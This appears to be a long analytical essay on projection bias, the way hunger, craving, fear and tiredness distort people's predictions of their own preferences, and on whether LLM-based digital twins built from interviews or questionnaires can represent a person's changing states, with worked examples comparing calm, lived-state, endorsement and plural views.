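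A builder who knew *a* could undo the error. If *a* is 0.5 and she says while hungry that the snack is worth 10 now and will be worth 7 after lunch, its true worth after lunch is (7 − 0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 4. But the builder can only measure *a* by asking her in both states, which already gives both true answers. The measurement would still be useful if *a* were the same for other questions, but Loewenstein and colleagues warn against assuming this. Someone who has never been addicted to cocaine may predict thirst much better than she predicts cocaine craving. They also note that a single *a* is too simple if full people predict their hunger well but hungry people predict fullness badly.

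The model assumes that people correctly predict the direction in which their preferences will change, even if they misjudge the size of the change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception, because people expect to get used to it but tend to find it more irritating instead. In the German experiments on generosity, people expected hunger to reduce giving far more than it did, which is the opposite of projection bias. These predictions were about strangers, but most people also said that hunger made them more selfish. Perhaps people underestimate how much hunger makes them want food but overestimate how much it changes their character, because they have so often heard that hungry people are unpleasant. If so, someone building a digital twin can't correct every prediction in the same direction.

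### Whether the error is equal in both directions

In the snack example, the employee's prediction is wrong by 3 points whether she makes it hungry or full. Fisher and Rangel (2014), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, tested whether real errors are equally large in both directions by asking people to bid money for foods. Some bid while hungry and others while full, and they knew which foods they would eat when hungry and which they would eat when full. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry.

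The model predicts nearly equal errors, because both equal *a* multiplied by the amount that hunger adds to the snack's worth. The errors alone don't determine *a*, which is about 0.5 if hunger adds 40 cents to the snack's worth and about 0.25 if it adds 80 cents. Calling either bid a mistake also assumes that the right price depends on the state in which people eat the snack, which is the lived-state view.

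Both errors came from how tasty people expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste, while perceived healthiness seemed to play no part. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*, Fisher and Rangel therefore suggest helping people predict taste more accurately. An interviewer who reminds the employee about her health may change her order, but probably won't help her predict how much she will enjoy the food.

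Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs that gives a rough value for *a*. On average, people who had just received a mug wanted $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. These guesses imply an *a* of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for buyers. Owning a mug isn't a visceral state, and these people were predicting each other's prices rather than their own. But they earned money for accurate guesses, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result.

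If the errors are usually this symmetrical, someone who has just eaten has no advantage in predicting what she will want. She may even have a disadvantage. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007) reports an experiment in which people chose a snack and earned money if they could go a week without eating it. Full people generally chose their favourite, while hungry people tended to choose one they liked less and were more likely to earn the money. A week of temptation includes many hungry moments, so the hungry people were predicting a state they were already in, and their success doesn't show that hunger improves judgment.

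### Craving for opioids and cigarettes

Drug craving is a harder test because it can be much stronger than ordinary hunger. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an eight-week study by Badger and colleagues of 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose. When the extra dose would come five days later, they chose either just before a scheduled dose, when they craved it, or just after. By the fifth day, their next regular dose would be overdue.

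| State when choosing | When the extra dose would come | Median value |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | Immediately | $75 |
| Craving | In five days | $60 |
| Just after a dose | In five days | $35 |

In the last two rows, the patients were choosing for the same future moment, when they would be craving the drug again. Having just had a dose lowered the value they put on an extra one by $25, more than the $15 difference between an immediate dose and one in five days. If an extra dose is worth nothing to someone who has just had one, *a* is 25/60 in the model, or about 0.42. If it is worth $10, *a* is 0.5.

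Thirteen patients are too few for these values to be precise, and cash is an awkward measure for people who might be tempted to spend it on heroin. The $35 also might not reflect a mistaken prediction. A patient who feels well may know exactly how bad the fifth day will be but care less about it than she would if she were already suffering. Both explanations lead to the same choice, so to tell them apart, the researchers would have to ask how strong she expected the craving to be, as well as what she would pay to relieve it.

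According to the reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap*, Sayette and colleagues asked smokers, only some of whom were craving a cigarette at the time, to make predictions about a later session in which they would be craving one. Those who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction underestimated how much they would value one later, according to *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*.

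Predictions over several years seem no better. Nordgren cites a survey of high school students who smoked. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent expected to be smoking five years later, but 43 percent were. Of those who smoked a pack a day, 30 percent expected to be smoking, but over 70 percent were. These students may have known what craving felt like but not expected to become more addicted, so the survey is weaker evidence than the experiments about changes of state.

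### Coats ordered on cold days

Projection bias should also affect purchases of things that last, because buyers will give too much weight to how they feel when they buy. Suppose a shopper will wear a coat for 200 days, and each day's wear is worth 50p to her in average weather but £1 when it is as cold as today. The coat is worth £100 to her if the weather is average overall. If *a* is 0.5, she expects each day's wear to be worth 75p, so she values the coat at £150 and buys it for £120. If the parcel arrives in average weather, she values the coat at £100, less than she paid, and sends it back.

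Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, found this pattern in catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that the probability of a return was 3.95 percent higher if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. The effect is small, but we would otherwise expect the opposite, because someone who orders a coat on a freezing day probably needs it soon and should be more likely to keep it.

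Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, discuss two other explanations for effects of this kind. People may expect today's weather to continue, in which case they are wrong about the weather and not about their tastes. Or the weather may draw attention to some features of a product, such as a coat's thick lining, and away from others.

The first of these explanations is less plausible for purchases that last for years. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* examined more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that the weather at the time strongly affected whether people bought convertibles, four-wheel drives or black cars. Few buyers can believe that the day's weather will last as long as they own the car. But warm weather may make them think about driving with the roof down and forget about parking in the rain. Under either explanation, the current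 weather influences an expensive choice about a future in which the weather will often be different.

### Memory of tiredness and pain

People could avoid these errors if they remembered their other states accurately. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006) tested how people in different states explain past behaviour. In their first experiment, 78 Amsterdam students read about a student who had studied less than he planned and blamed tiredness. Some had just done a tiring memory task. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who hadn't done the task rated the influence of his tiredness at 4.0 on average, compared with 4.8 for those who had done it for ten minutes and 5.5 for those who had done it for twenty.

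In another experiment, forty students judged their own performance. They memorised 12-digit numbers while holding one arm in ice water. After they had spent ten minutes on another task, the researchers told them, falsely, that they had done badly on the memory test. Half then put an arm back in ice water, the others put an arm in water at room temperature, and everyone rated how much the cold had affected their memory. The average rating was 5.4 among the students who were in pain again and 4.4 among those who were comfortable. The comfortable students were more likely to blame themselves, for example for a lack of motivation.

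Nordgren and colleagues conclude that comfortable people underestimate the influence of past pain, but the ratings don't show this, because nobody knows what the right rating was. Students who took the test without pain remembered 6.4 digits on average, and those in ice water remembered 5.5. If a loss of less than one digit deserves a rating of about 4, the comfortable students were nearly right and the students in pain exaggerated.

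The experiments show that people's accounts of their past change with their present state. They measured explanations, not preferences, but the builder of a digital twin often has to rely on explanations to interpret a choice. Suppose a patient panics and leaves before a brain scan. A month later, she may tell an interviewer that she doesn't like making a fuss about her health. The builder could then mistake a few minutes of terror for a lasting attitude to medicine.

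### Experience, warnings and imagination

Experience doesn't seem to remove the gap. People get hungry every day and still mispredict what they will want to eat, and the patients Badger and colleagues studied had plenty of experience of craving. The women who had given birth before changed their minds about anaesthesia too. But most of these studies didn't compare experienced people with beginners, so experience may still make the errors smaller. Nordgren's claim that the gap seems to be "impervious to learning and experience" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

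People can also learn a rule about their own behavior without learning to predict what they will want. Loewenstein and colleagues note that a shopper may know she buys too much when hungry and still do it each time. She can use that knowledge by eating before she goes. Nordgren tells a story about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who was addicted to opium and hired porters to keep him out of opium dens. When the craving returned, he hired more porters to chase away the first ones. Coleridge knew he would want opium, but he underestimated how far he would go to get it.

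Telling students to correct for their own state had no effect in the remaining experiment by Nordgren and colleagues, in which 148 students judged the same story about the tired student. The researchers asked some of the rested students to answer as if they were tired, and some of the tired ones not to let their tiredness influence them. The tired students who received these instructions still rated the influence of tiredness at 5.1 and the rested ones at 4.1, about the same difference as among students who received no instructions. But a single instruction is a weak test, because it told the students what to correct for but not how much.

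A more specific prompt has helped with predictions about illness. In a 1978 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson later found that asking healthy people to think carefully about how people adapt sometimes brought their predictions closer to patients' ratings. Prompts meant to stop people focusing only on the illness made the predictions worse. So it matters what the interviewer asks people to think about.

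Steinmetz, Tausen and Risen (2017), in *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior*, found that vividly imagining being cold or hungry changed which activities people preferred and how large a portion of food they chose. It changed what they wanted at the time but not what they said they preferred in general. This suggests that imagining hunger makes people slightly hungry instead of teaching them what hunger is like. An interviewer could use this kind of imagining to get answers closer to those the employee would give at five o'clock, but would then need to let the effect wear off before asking about anything else.

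A later paper, *Pleasure or Health?* (2020), gives only weak support. People who imagined the process of eating chocolate cookies wanted them more, while those who imagined the outcome did not, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). This wasn't a direct replication, because participants imagined eating rather than being hungry. Even a reliable shift in the right direction could be too small or too large, so the best check would be to compare what the same person says when imagining hunger with what she says when she is hungry.

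People have less experience to draw on when they imagine an unfamiliar state. In *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), 139 students tried to imagine how someone would react to testicular cancer or to nearly losing a baby in childbirth. None had been through either, but about half listed an experience they considered similar, such as a serious flu, a boyfriend's infidelity or anger at a professor over unfair marks. If a digital twin's builder asks a healthy 20-year-old what she would want while struggling to breathe, she may base her answer on an equally remote experience.

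### Asking calm people what they would want when afraid

People's predictions of their own preferences would be especially useful for fear, because a builder shouldn't frighten someone just to see what they say. There is less evidence about fear than about hunger, though. Nordgren describes a study in which researchers asked students whether they would perform an embarrassing mime in front of their class a week later for a small payment. When the day came, far fewer were willing than had said they would be. The students may have underestimated their embarrassment, but people also give more weight to anything unpleasant once it is imminent, so the study doesn't show that failing to predict fear caused the change.

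People may also understate their disgust when a question is hypothetical. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people paid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the choice was real than they said they would hypothetically. The proposed explanation is that people underestimate how disgusting a food will be when it isn't in front of them. The builder therefore can't treat every hypothetical price as too high, even though people often exaggerate what they would pay for something pleasant.

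These findings weaken the calm view's claim that calm, informed judgments leave out less. Railton's fully informed adviser would know the snack will be worth 10 to the employee when she is hungry, but the real employee, answering after lunch, says 7. A defender of the calm view who treats her answer as the adviser's will sometimes give her less of what she wants than the adviser would recommend.

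The problem is smaller for questions about values. A woman who is calm can say that she cares about her independence without predicting what she would want in another state. She does have to predict if the interviewer asks whether she would refuse a ventilator even while fighting for breath. Anyone who holds the calm view can therefore rely on her first answer more than her second. For the second question, it would help to show her what she said the last time she was breathless. That record would replace part of the prediction, although she would still have to judge how much weight to give it.

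Answers given in a hot state need the same caution. *Hot-cold empathy gap* gives the example of cancer patients who choose a treatment straight after hearing their diagnosis, when they may not appreciate how differently they will feel later. If fear leads a patient to choose an operation with effects that last for years, her choice includes a prediction of how she will feel about them when calm, which she is badly placed to make. Projection bias therefore doesn't justify simply replacing calm answers with frightened ones.

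When a person mispredicts what they will want in another state, other people can't easily correct the prediction. Van Boven and colleagues argue that we predict how someone else will react by first imagining our own reaction, so our errors about ourselves carry over to them. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021), which applies the model of projection bias to tiredness, cites a 2020 experiment by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch in which people projected their own present feelings about work onto others. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (2026) reports that people with dementia and their carers agreed more about present health scenarios than about hypothetical future ones. A well-rested builder of a digital twin who corrects the employee's predictions by intuition may add their own projection bias to hers.

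A calm person asked "what would you want if you were afraid?" therefore tends to give an answer between their calm and fearful preferences. Suppose a patient rates her wish for a sedative at 2 out of 10 when calm and 9 when panicking inside a scanner. If *a* is 0.5, she will predict while calm that her rating during a panic would be 5.5. A twin that used this prediction to represent her panic would ask for the sedative much less urgently than she would.

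If the interviewer asks "What should the staff do if you panic?", she has to give an instruction rather than a prediction. She could tell them to stop the scan whenever she asks, even if she has no idea how likely she is to ask. On the endorsement view, that instruction has authority because it is her decision. But if she tells them to continue no matter what she says, her decision depends on how bad she expects the panic to be, so the interviewer should find out whether she has ever felt it.

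## What digital twins record and reproduce

A twin can distinguish the answers someone gave when hungry from those she gave when calm only if the builder knows which state she was in each time. Builders collect a great deal about people, including their childhoods, their views on policing and whether they would pay $5.98 for a bottle of detergent. But the best-known projects don't mention recording whether people were hungry, tired or afraid while they answered.

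### How builders make a twin

Most builders use an existing language model rather than creating a new one for each person. They give it a long text about the person, then a question and an instruction to answer as she would.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) based each twin on an interview. An automated interviewer spent two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, making up follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To ask a twin a question, the researchers gave a language model the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate them.

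In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from questionnaires instead. Over four sessions, a panel of about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping. Each person's questions and answers came to about 128,000 characters. The fourth session repeated some of the earlier questions, and the twin received only the later answers. This keeps the profile simple but discards the best evidence of how a person's answers vary. If the employee answered a question one way when hungry in the first session and another way when full in the fourth, her twin would receive only the second answer.

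A builder can also use a person's writings. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes two methods, which builders can combine. Fine-tuning trains a language model further on her emails, messages and essays, so that it picks up her tone and preferences. Retrieval looks up relevant passages from her documents each time someone asks the twin a question.

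A person's writing contains traces of their state, since an angry email usually sounds angry. But fine-tuning mixes angry emails with calm ones, without labels to distinguish them. Messages usually have timestamps, so a builder could roughly guess hunger from the time of day, as Read and van Leeuwen did. Annoni and colleagues point out that transcripts also lose tone of voice, facial expressions and pauses, which often help a listener notice that someone is frightened.

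Park and colleagues mention no record of hunger or mood in the main text of their paper, and Peng and colleagues list neither among their categories of question. Their personality questionnaire includes an item on whether someone is "depressed, blue", but as a general trait rather than a current mood. If someone happened to tell an interviewer that she was hungry, the model would have to work out which of her other answers her hunger had affected.

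### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People often change their answers, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match all of them. Researchers therefore usually divide the twin's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement. If a twin gives the same answer as the person to 68 percent of questions, and the person repeats 80 percent of her own answers two weeks later, the twin scores

68 / 80 = 85 percent

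In 2024, Park and colleagues tested digital twins built from two-hour interviews on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. On average, the twins matched people's answers 68.85 percent of the time, and people matched their own answers 81.25 percent of the time when asked again two weeks later. The twins' reported score of 85 percent, an impressive early result, measures their accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the share of questions they answered correctly. Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent on the same scale, so the interview added 14 points.

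*Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats this gain as the best existing estimate of what an interview adds to a demographic stereotype, but stresses that the test covers only questionnaires and set tasks and doesn't follow people over time. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview is enough to get a sense of someone's attitudes but not nearly enough to capture the whole person.

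The division also treats every changed answer as noise. Suppose the employee answers 100 questions after lunch and again two weeks later when she is hungry. She changes 20 answers, 10 because of hunger and 10 through carelessness. A twin that matched 68 of her original answers scores 68/80, or 85 percent. If she had also eaten before the second session, she would have changed only the 10 careless answers, and the same twin would score 68/90, or 76 percent. Failing to control for hunger therefore makes the twin look more accurate than it is.

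These numbers are invented. Ordinary hunger probably changes few answers to a survey about politics and family life, but the distortion could be much larger for a twin that orders food or answers questions about pain relief.

Nor is 100 percent the highest possible score. Suppose someone has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question, and gives it 90 percent of the time. Her answers on two occasions will agree

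0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

of the time. A twin that always gave her usual answer would match 90 percent of her answers on either occasion, and so would score 90/82, or 110 percent. A twin that scores 85 percent may therefore be further from the best possible result than it seems. One that also knew how hunger changed her answers could do better still, but nobody could tell without testing it on answers for which someone had recorded her state.

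### Newer results and unfamiliar questions

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Twins built from interviews answered 69.4 percent of the survey questions correctly, and twins built from interviews and questionnaires 72.8 percent. People repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers, and dividing the twins' averages by that figure gives scores of about 87 and 92 percent. Adding questionnaires thus helped more than two years of progress in language models, which hardly changed the score of twins built from interviews alone. The comparison between the two versions of the paper is rough, because how often people repeated their own answers also differs between them.

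Most early tests used well-known surveys and experiments, but Peng and colleagues invited members of their panel back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news, and asked each person's twin the same questions. They compared the answers on 164 outcomes, using accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 83 percent. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

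| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 63% | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 73% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 75% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 75% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins that know only their demographics might both say 3. Twins with full profiles might say 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person. The right order might be enough for a market researcher, but it is less useful in a twin that speaks for one person, because knowing that the employee likes chocolate more than her colleague does doesn't show what she wants at five o'clock.

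A correlation of 0.20 is weak, but not only because of the language model. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles, together with up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The profiles apparently lacked much of what determined people's answers. That could include their state on the day, carelessness, or anything else they hadn't been asked about. The 0.20 also isn't adjusted for people's own inconsistency, so it can't be compared directly with the 85 percent.

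Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on data from the same panel. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent across 17 tasks. Most correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

The revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging about whether twins capture individual differences. Twins built from interviews and questionnaires agreed with their own person on 73 percent of answers, and with a generic simulation that knew nothing about that person on 64 percent. Peng and colleagues had found that full twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. The better model and the interviews may both have helped, but so may the overlap between the questionnaires and the test, since both asked about attitudes. The results on unfamiliar questions are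 more relevant to a builder who wants a twin to handle decisions that nobody anticipated.

In five games played for real money, even the revised twins predicted people's choices no more accurately than a guess that everyone would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect what they do when money or reputation is at stake.

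Twins also tend to choose the sensible option more often than people do. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45 percent of people typically refuse it, apparently because they think harm from acting is worse than harm from doing nothing. In five of the models Zhang and Ma tested, between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of twins refused. The twins' answers come from the model and are nearly the same for everyone, so they don't meet the standard of the calm view. Railton's adviser starts from one person's own tastes and circumstances. A woman who would still refuse the vaccine after a week of calm thought would get a twin that accepts it.

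### Changing answers about who should get a kidney

Asking people the same questions twice shows how often they change their answers, but little about why. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) questioned people more often, in up to five sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

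Response stability is the share of times a person made her most common choice for a repeated pair. If she saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times, her stability is 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Two answers to the same pair would differ more often than this. Someone who departs from her usual choice at random 20 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

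Model stability concerns how a person weighs the patients' details. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to her 60 choices in each session, and then had the models from two sessions predict her choices for the same 10,000 random pairs. If *p* is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

model stability = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

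Two models that agree on 85 percent of pairs, when chance would give 50 percent, have a stability of 0.7. Stability was slightly lower when more time had passed between the sessions (a correlation of −0.12).

A person can be unstable on one measure and not on the other. For example, 55 people kept switching between two patients while caring about the same things throughout, perhaps because they found the hard cases nearly balanced. Another 153 were in the less stable half on both measures. Some of them may have changed their minds about what matters, but a model fitted to 60 inconsistent choices is imprecise, so part of the apparent change could be chance.

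The more consistent people tended to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have got tired and taken shortcuts, in which case an AI system should arguably copy their earlier choices, or that they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should copy the later ones. Because the choices would look the same either way, the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

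The study mentions attention, fatigue and time of day as possible causes of change that should carry no moral weight. It shows that moral choices shift within days, but its main text describes no measure of hunger, fear or mood, so it doesn't show how much passing states contribute. Comparing switches within and between sessions could help to answer that. Hunger changes little during one short session, so if people switched as often within a session as between sessions, hunger would be an unlikely cause of most of the switching. But the published stability measure combines the two kinds of switch.

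Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Digital twins will probably also work worst for changeable people, and the usual score can hide this because it divides the twin's match rate by the rate at which the person repeats her own answers. A twin that matches 75 percent of a steady person's answers scores 83 percent if she repeats 90 percent of them herself, while a twin that matches only 60 percent of a changeable person's answers scores 92 percent if she repeats 65 percent.

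### Telling a model that someone is hungry

A builder who has only the employee's after-lunch answers might try telling the model that she is now hungry. But the model might repeat common beliefs about hunger instead of predicting what she would do, because language models learn from text, which surely contains far more casual remarks about hungry people than measurements of them. The German experiments on generosity showed that people greatly overestimate how much hunger reduces giving, so a twin that had learned this belief could predict that she would give much less when hungry than she actually would.

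Park and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Zhang and Ma tested digital twins, but none of them compared a twin's "hungry" or "frightened" answers with the same person's answers in that state. Their tests therefore can't confirm or rule out the worry, though they provide some indirect evidence for and against it.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins, like people, tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the famous version was in the model's training text. Across five published experiments, Park and colleagues found that even their best-informed twins overstated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9. The idea that hunger makes people selfish is at least as familiar as most findings in psychology, so twins may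 well reproduce and exaggerate it too.

On the other hand, twins often respond too little to circumstances. When Peng and colleagues asked people and twins to imagine themselves in various scenarios, the scenario affected the twins' answers less than the people's. Zhang and Ma had models predict the answers people gave during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied what the prompt said about the date and the news. The models could usually identify the date and the events when asked, but the information hardly affected their predictions. For one model, accuracy stayed between 76.5 and 77.0 percent whatever the prompt said. A model might likewise correctly report that the employee is hungry but still order the apple.

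The wording of the prompt may contribute to this. Peng and colleagues told the model to "Remain consistent with the persona's previous answers and stated traits." This works for imitating someone whose preferences stay the same all day. But if someone gave all her previous answers after lunch, the instruction pushes the model towards answering as she would after lunch, even when it is meant to represent her at five o'clock.

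Researchers could test the worry directly by repeating March and colleagues' experiment with digital twins. They could build twins of people who had faced the same choices both hungry and fed, tell the model which state each person was in, and see whether hunger reduced the twins' gifts to charity more than the people's own. They would need unpublished results, because the model may have learned the published ones. They would also need to compare each twin with its own person, because a model that made everyone slightly more likely to choose pizza when hungry could reproduce the average effect of hunger and still be wrong about the people who choose salad.

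### Whether "twin" is the right word

Annoni and colleagues argue that calling current systems "twins" overstates what they can do. In engineering, a digital twin receives a continuous stream of data from the object it represents. By that standard, a car's dashboard display is a twin, because sensors keep it up to date, but a static three-dimensional model of the car isn't, however exact. A twin made from one interview with the employee resembles the static model, because it receives no new data when she gets hungry at four o'clock.

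They consider three things "digital twin" could mean when it represents a person. The least demanding meaning requires only that the twin give answers that people who know the person would accept as hers. They doubt that current systems manage even this, and cite an experiment in which experts and readers of a philosophy blog could generally tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model fine-tuned on his works. A stronger meaning also requires the twin to draw on the facts, memories and experiences that shaped the person, and to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The strongest requires the twin to have experiences like hers, which current models almost certainly don't have.

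Few builders would accept the strongest reading, and a twin can order a snack without feeling hungry. The Dennett experiment is also weak evidence about present systems, since it involved one man, ten questions and a model now several generations old. The argument about missing information is better, because even a more capable model can't recover a state that left no trace in the text, and Annoni and colleagues note that the texts builders use leave out people's inner states.

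They also ask which version of a person a twin should reflect, given that people change and a trained model stays the same. They mainly have in mind beliefs and preferences that develop over years, but the question applies equally to changes within a day. But their least demanding interpretation lets builders avoid the question. They accept that people's answers vary with recent conversations and bodily states, and conclude that a twin needn't match what someone would say in each situation, partly because in most cases nobody could check.

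That seems too lenient for a system presented as holding someone's values. A twin could copy the employee's jokes, spelling and opinions well enough to convince her sister, and still answer all day as she would after lunch. The effect of hunger is also easy to check, because the builder can ask her again at five, when she is probably hungry.

What a digital twin is called matters most when other people rely on it. Annoni and colleagues worry that relatives who must decide for an unconscious patient will defer to something described as her "psychological twin", even when they know her wishes better. One alternative they discuss is "role-player", because the system performs a person as an actor performs a character. Peng and colleagues suggest "comparative profiles", which fits their finding that twins are better at ranking people than at matching them. Either name would lower expectations,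 but the builder would still have to choose which state to represent, such as hungry or full.

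## How a digital twin would handle states under each view

Suppose the builder asks the employee on 20 days whether she would like a chocolate bar at five o'clock the next afternoon. On ten days she is hungry, and she says yes eight times. On the other ten she has just eaten, and she says yes three times. Before choosing which answers the twin should copy, the builder has to know whether hunger changed them, because someone undecided about chocolate would also say yes on some days and no on others.

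### Separating hunger from chance

One way to check is to imagine writing the 20 answers on cards, 11 with yes and 9 with no, and dealing ten of them at random into a "hungry" pile. The chance that this pile contains exactly *k* yeses is

P(*k*) = C(11, *k*) × C(9, 10 − *k*) / C(20, 10)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*. The pile contains eight or more yeses in about 3.5 percent of deals, and three or fewer in another 3.5 percent. If hunger made no difference, a gap at least this large would therefore appear about 7 times in 100. That is suggestive, but it misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100.

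The size of the effect is much less certain. Eight yeses out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate from about 49 to 94 percent, and three out of ten with a rate from about 11 to 60 percent, so the real difference could be more than 70 points or close to zero. If another 20 days of answers came in the same proportions, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4 times in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller shift, from 50 to 60 percent, the builder would need about 390 answers in each state, or more than two years of daily questions.

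The employee also contradicts herself when her state stays the same. Of the 90 pairs of answers from two hungry days or two full days, 37 disagree (41 percent). Of the 100 pairs that combine a hungry day with a full one, 62 disagree. So about two thirds of the disagreement between her hungry and full answers would probably occur even if her hunger didn't change.

The 20 answers are better evidence of what she usually says in each state. If every long-run rate of yes answers was equally likely beforehand, there is a 97 percent chance she says yes more often than no when hungry and an 89 percent chance she says no more often than yes when full.

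This assumes that each day's answer is independent of the others. If she remembers what she said yesterday and repeats it, her 20 answers contain less information than 20 independent ones would. If the hungry days were all in January and the full ones all in June, a new diet could explain the gap, so the builder should spread both kinds of day across the whole period.

### What the twin would answer

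If the gap is real, the four views lead to different answers about the chocolate bar:

| View | Bring the bar? | What the builder still needs to know | What the maker could honestly claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Probably not | What she would choose for her hungry self, given the facts and time to think | This is our best estimate of her calm, informed choice |
| Lived-state | Yes | Whether she will be hungry at five, and how the bar feels to her then | This is what she will probably want when it comes |
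| Endorsement | Unknown | Which of her answers she wants the twin to use | She told us to answer for her in this way |
| Plural | Depends on the weights | How much she wants the bar in each state | Her answers differ, and we chose this rule for combining them |

The calm view's answer of "probably not" is uncertain, because Railton's adviser might well tell her hungry self to have the bar. The builder can test this by reminding her after lunch how often she wanted chocolate when she was hungry, then asking again. If she now says yes seven times out of ten, she had probably been underestimating her appetite. If she still says yes only three times, she seems to know about the appetite and want something else anyway. Even then, the builder would have only an estimate of her calm choice, and calling it her true preference assumes that the calm view is right.

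On the lived-state view, the twin's answer depends on when the bar will be delivered. If it were coming just after lunch, the twin should say no. The twin's builder would also want answers collected at the moment of delivery, because the employee gave all 20 of her answers a day ahead and might choose differently once the bar is within reach. The twin would have no answer about outcomes the employee won't live through. A builder who follows this view can claim to predict what she will want, but has no basis for saying that what she wants then expresses a lasting value.

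On the endorsement view, the 20 answers can't determine what the twin should say until she decides which of them should count. The builder also has to ask her to make that decision, both when she is hungry and when she is full. If she nearly always chooses her lunchtime answers in both states, the twin should say no, and the builder can say that she authorised it. If she favours the answers from whichever state she is in when asked, the builder can't honestly say that she has chosen between them.

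Defenders of the plural view can have the twin report both rates and let the user decide. If it has to give a single answer, the builder needs a weight *w* for her hungry answers, and the combined rate of yeses is

0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*

which is above one half when *w* is more than 0.4. But this counts how often she says yes, not how much she cares, so a strong craving could justify bringing the bar even with a lower weight. The maker shouldn't describe the result as her true preference, because a different weight would have changed it.

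None of these answers shows what she values, because she might care about her health equally on all 20 days. To learn what she values, the builder has to ask what matters to her and why, and check whether those answers also change with hunger. If they don't, the builder can reasonably claim to have found a stable concern for her health, but eating one chocolate bar may or may not conflict with that concern.

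### Patients who can't answer

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who tries to choose as the patient would have. Surrogates often guess wrong, and many find the task very stressful. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people with the patient's characteristics tend to want. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own values and reasons.

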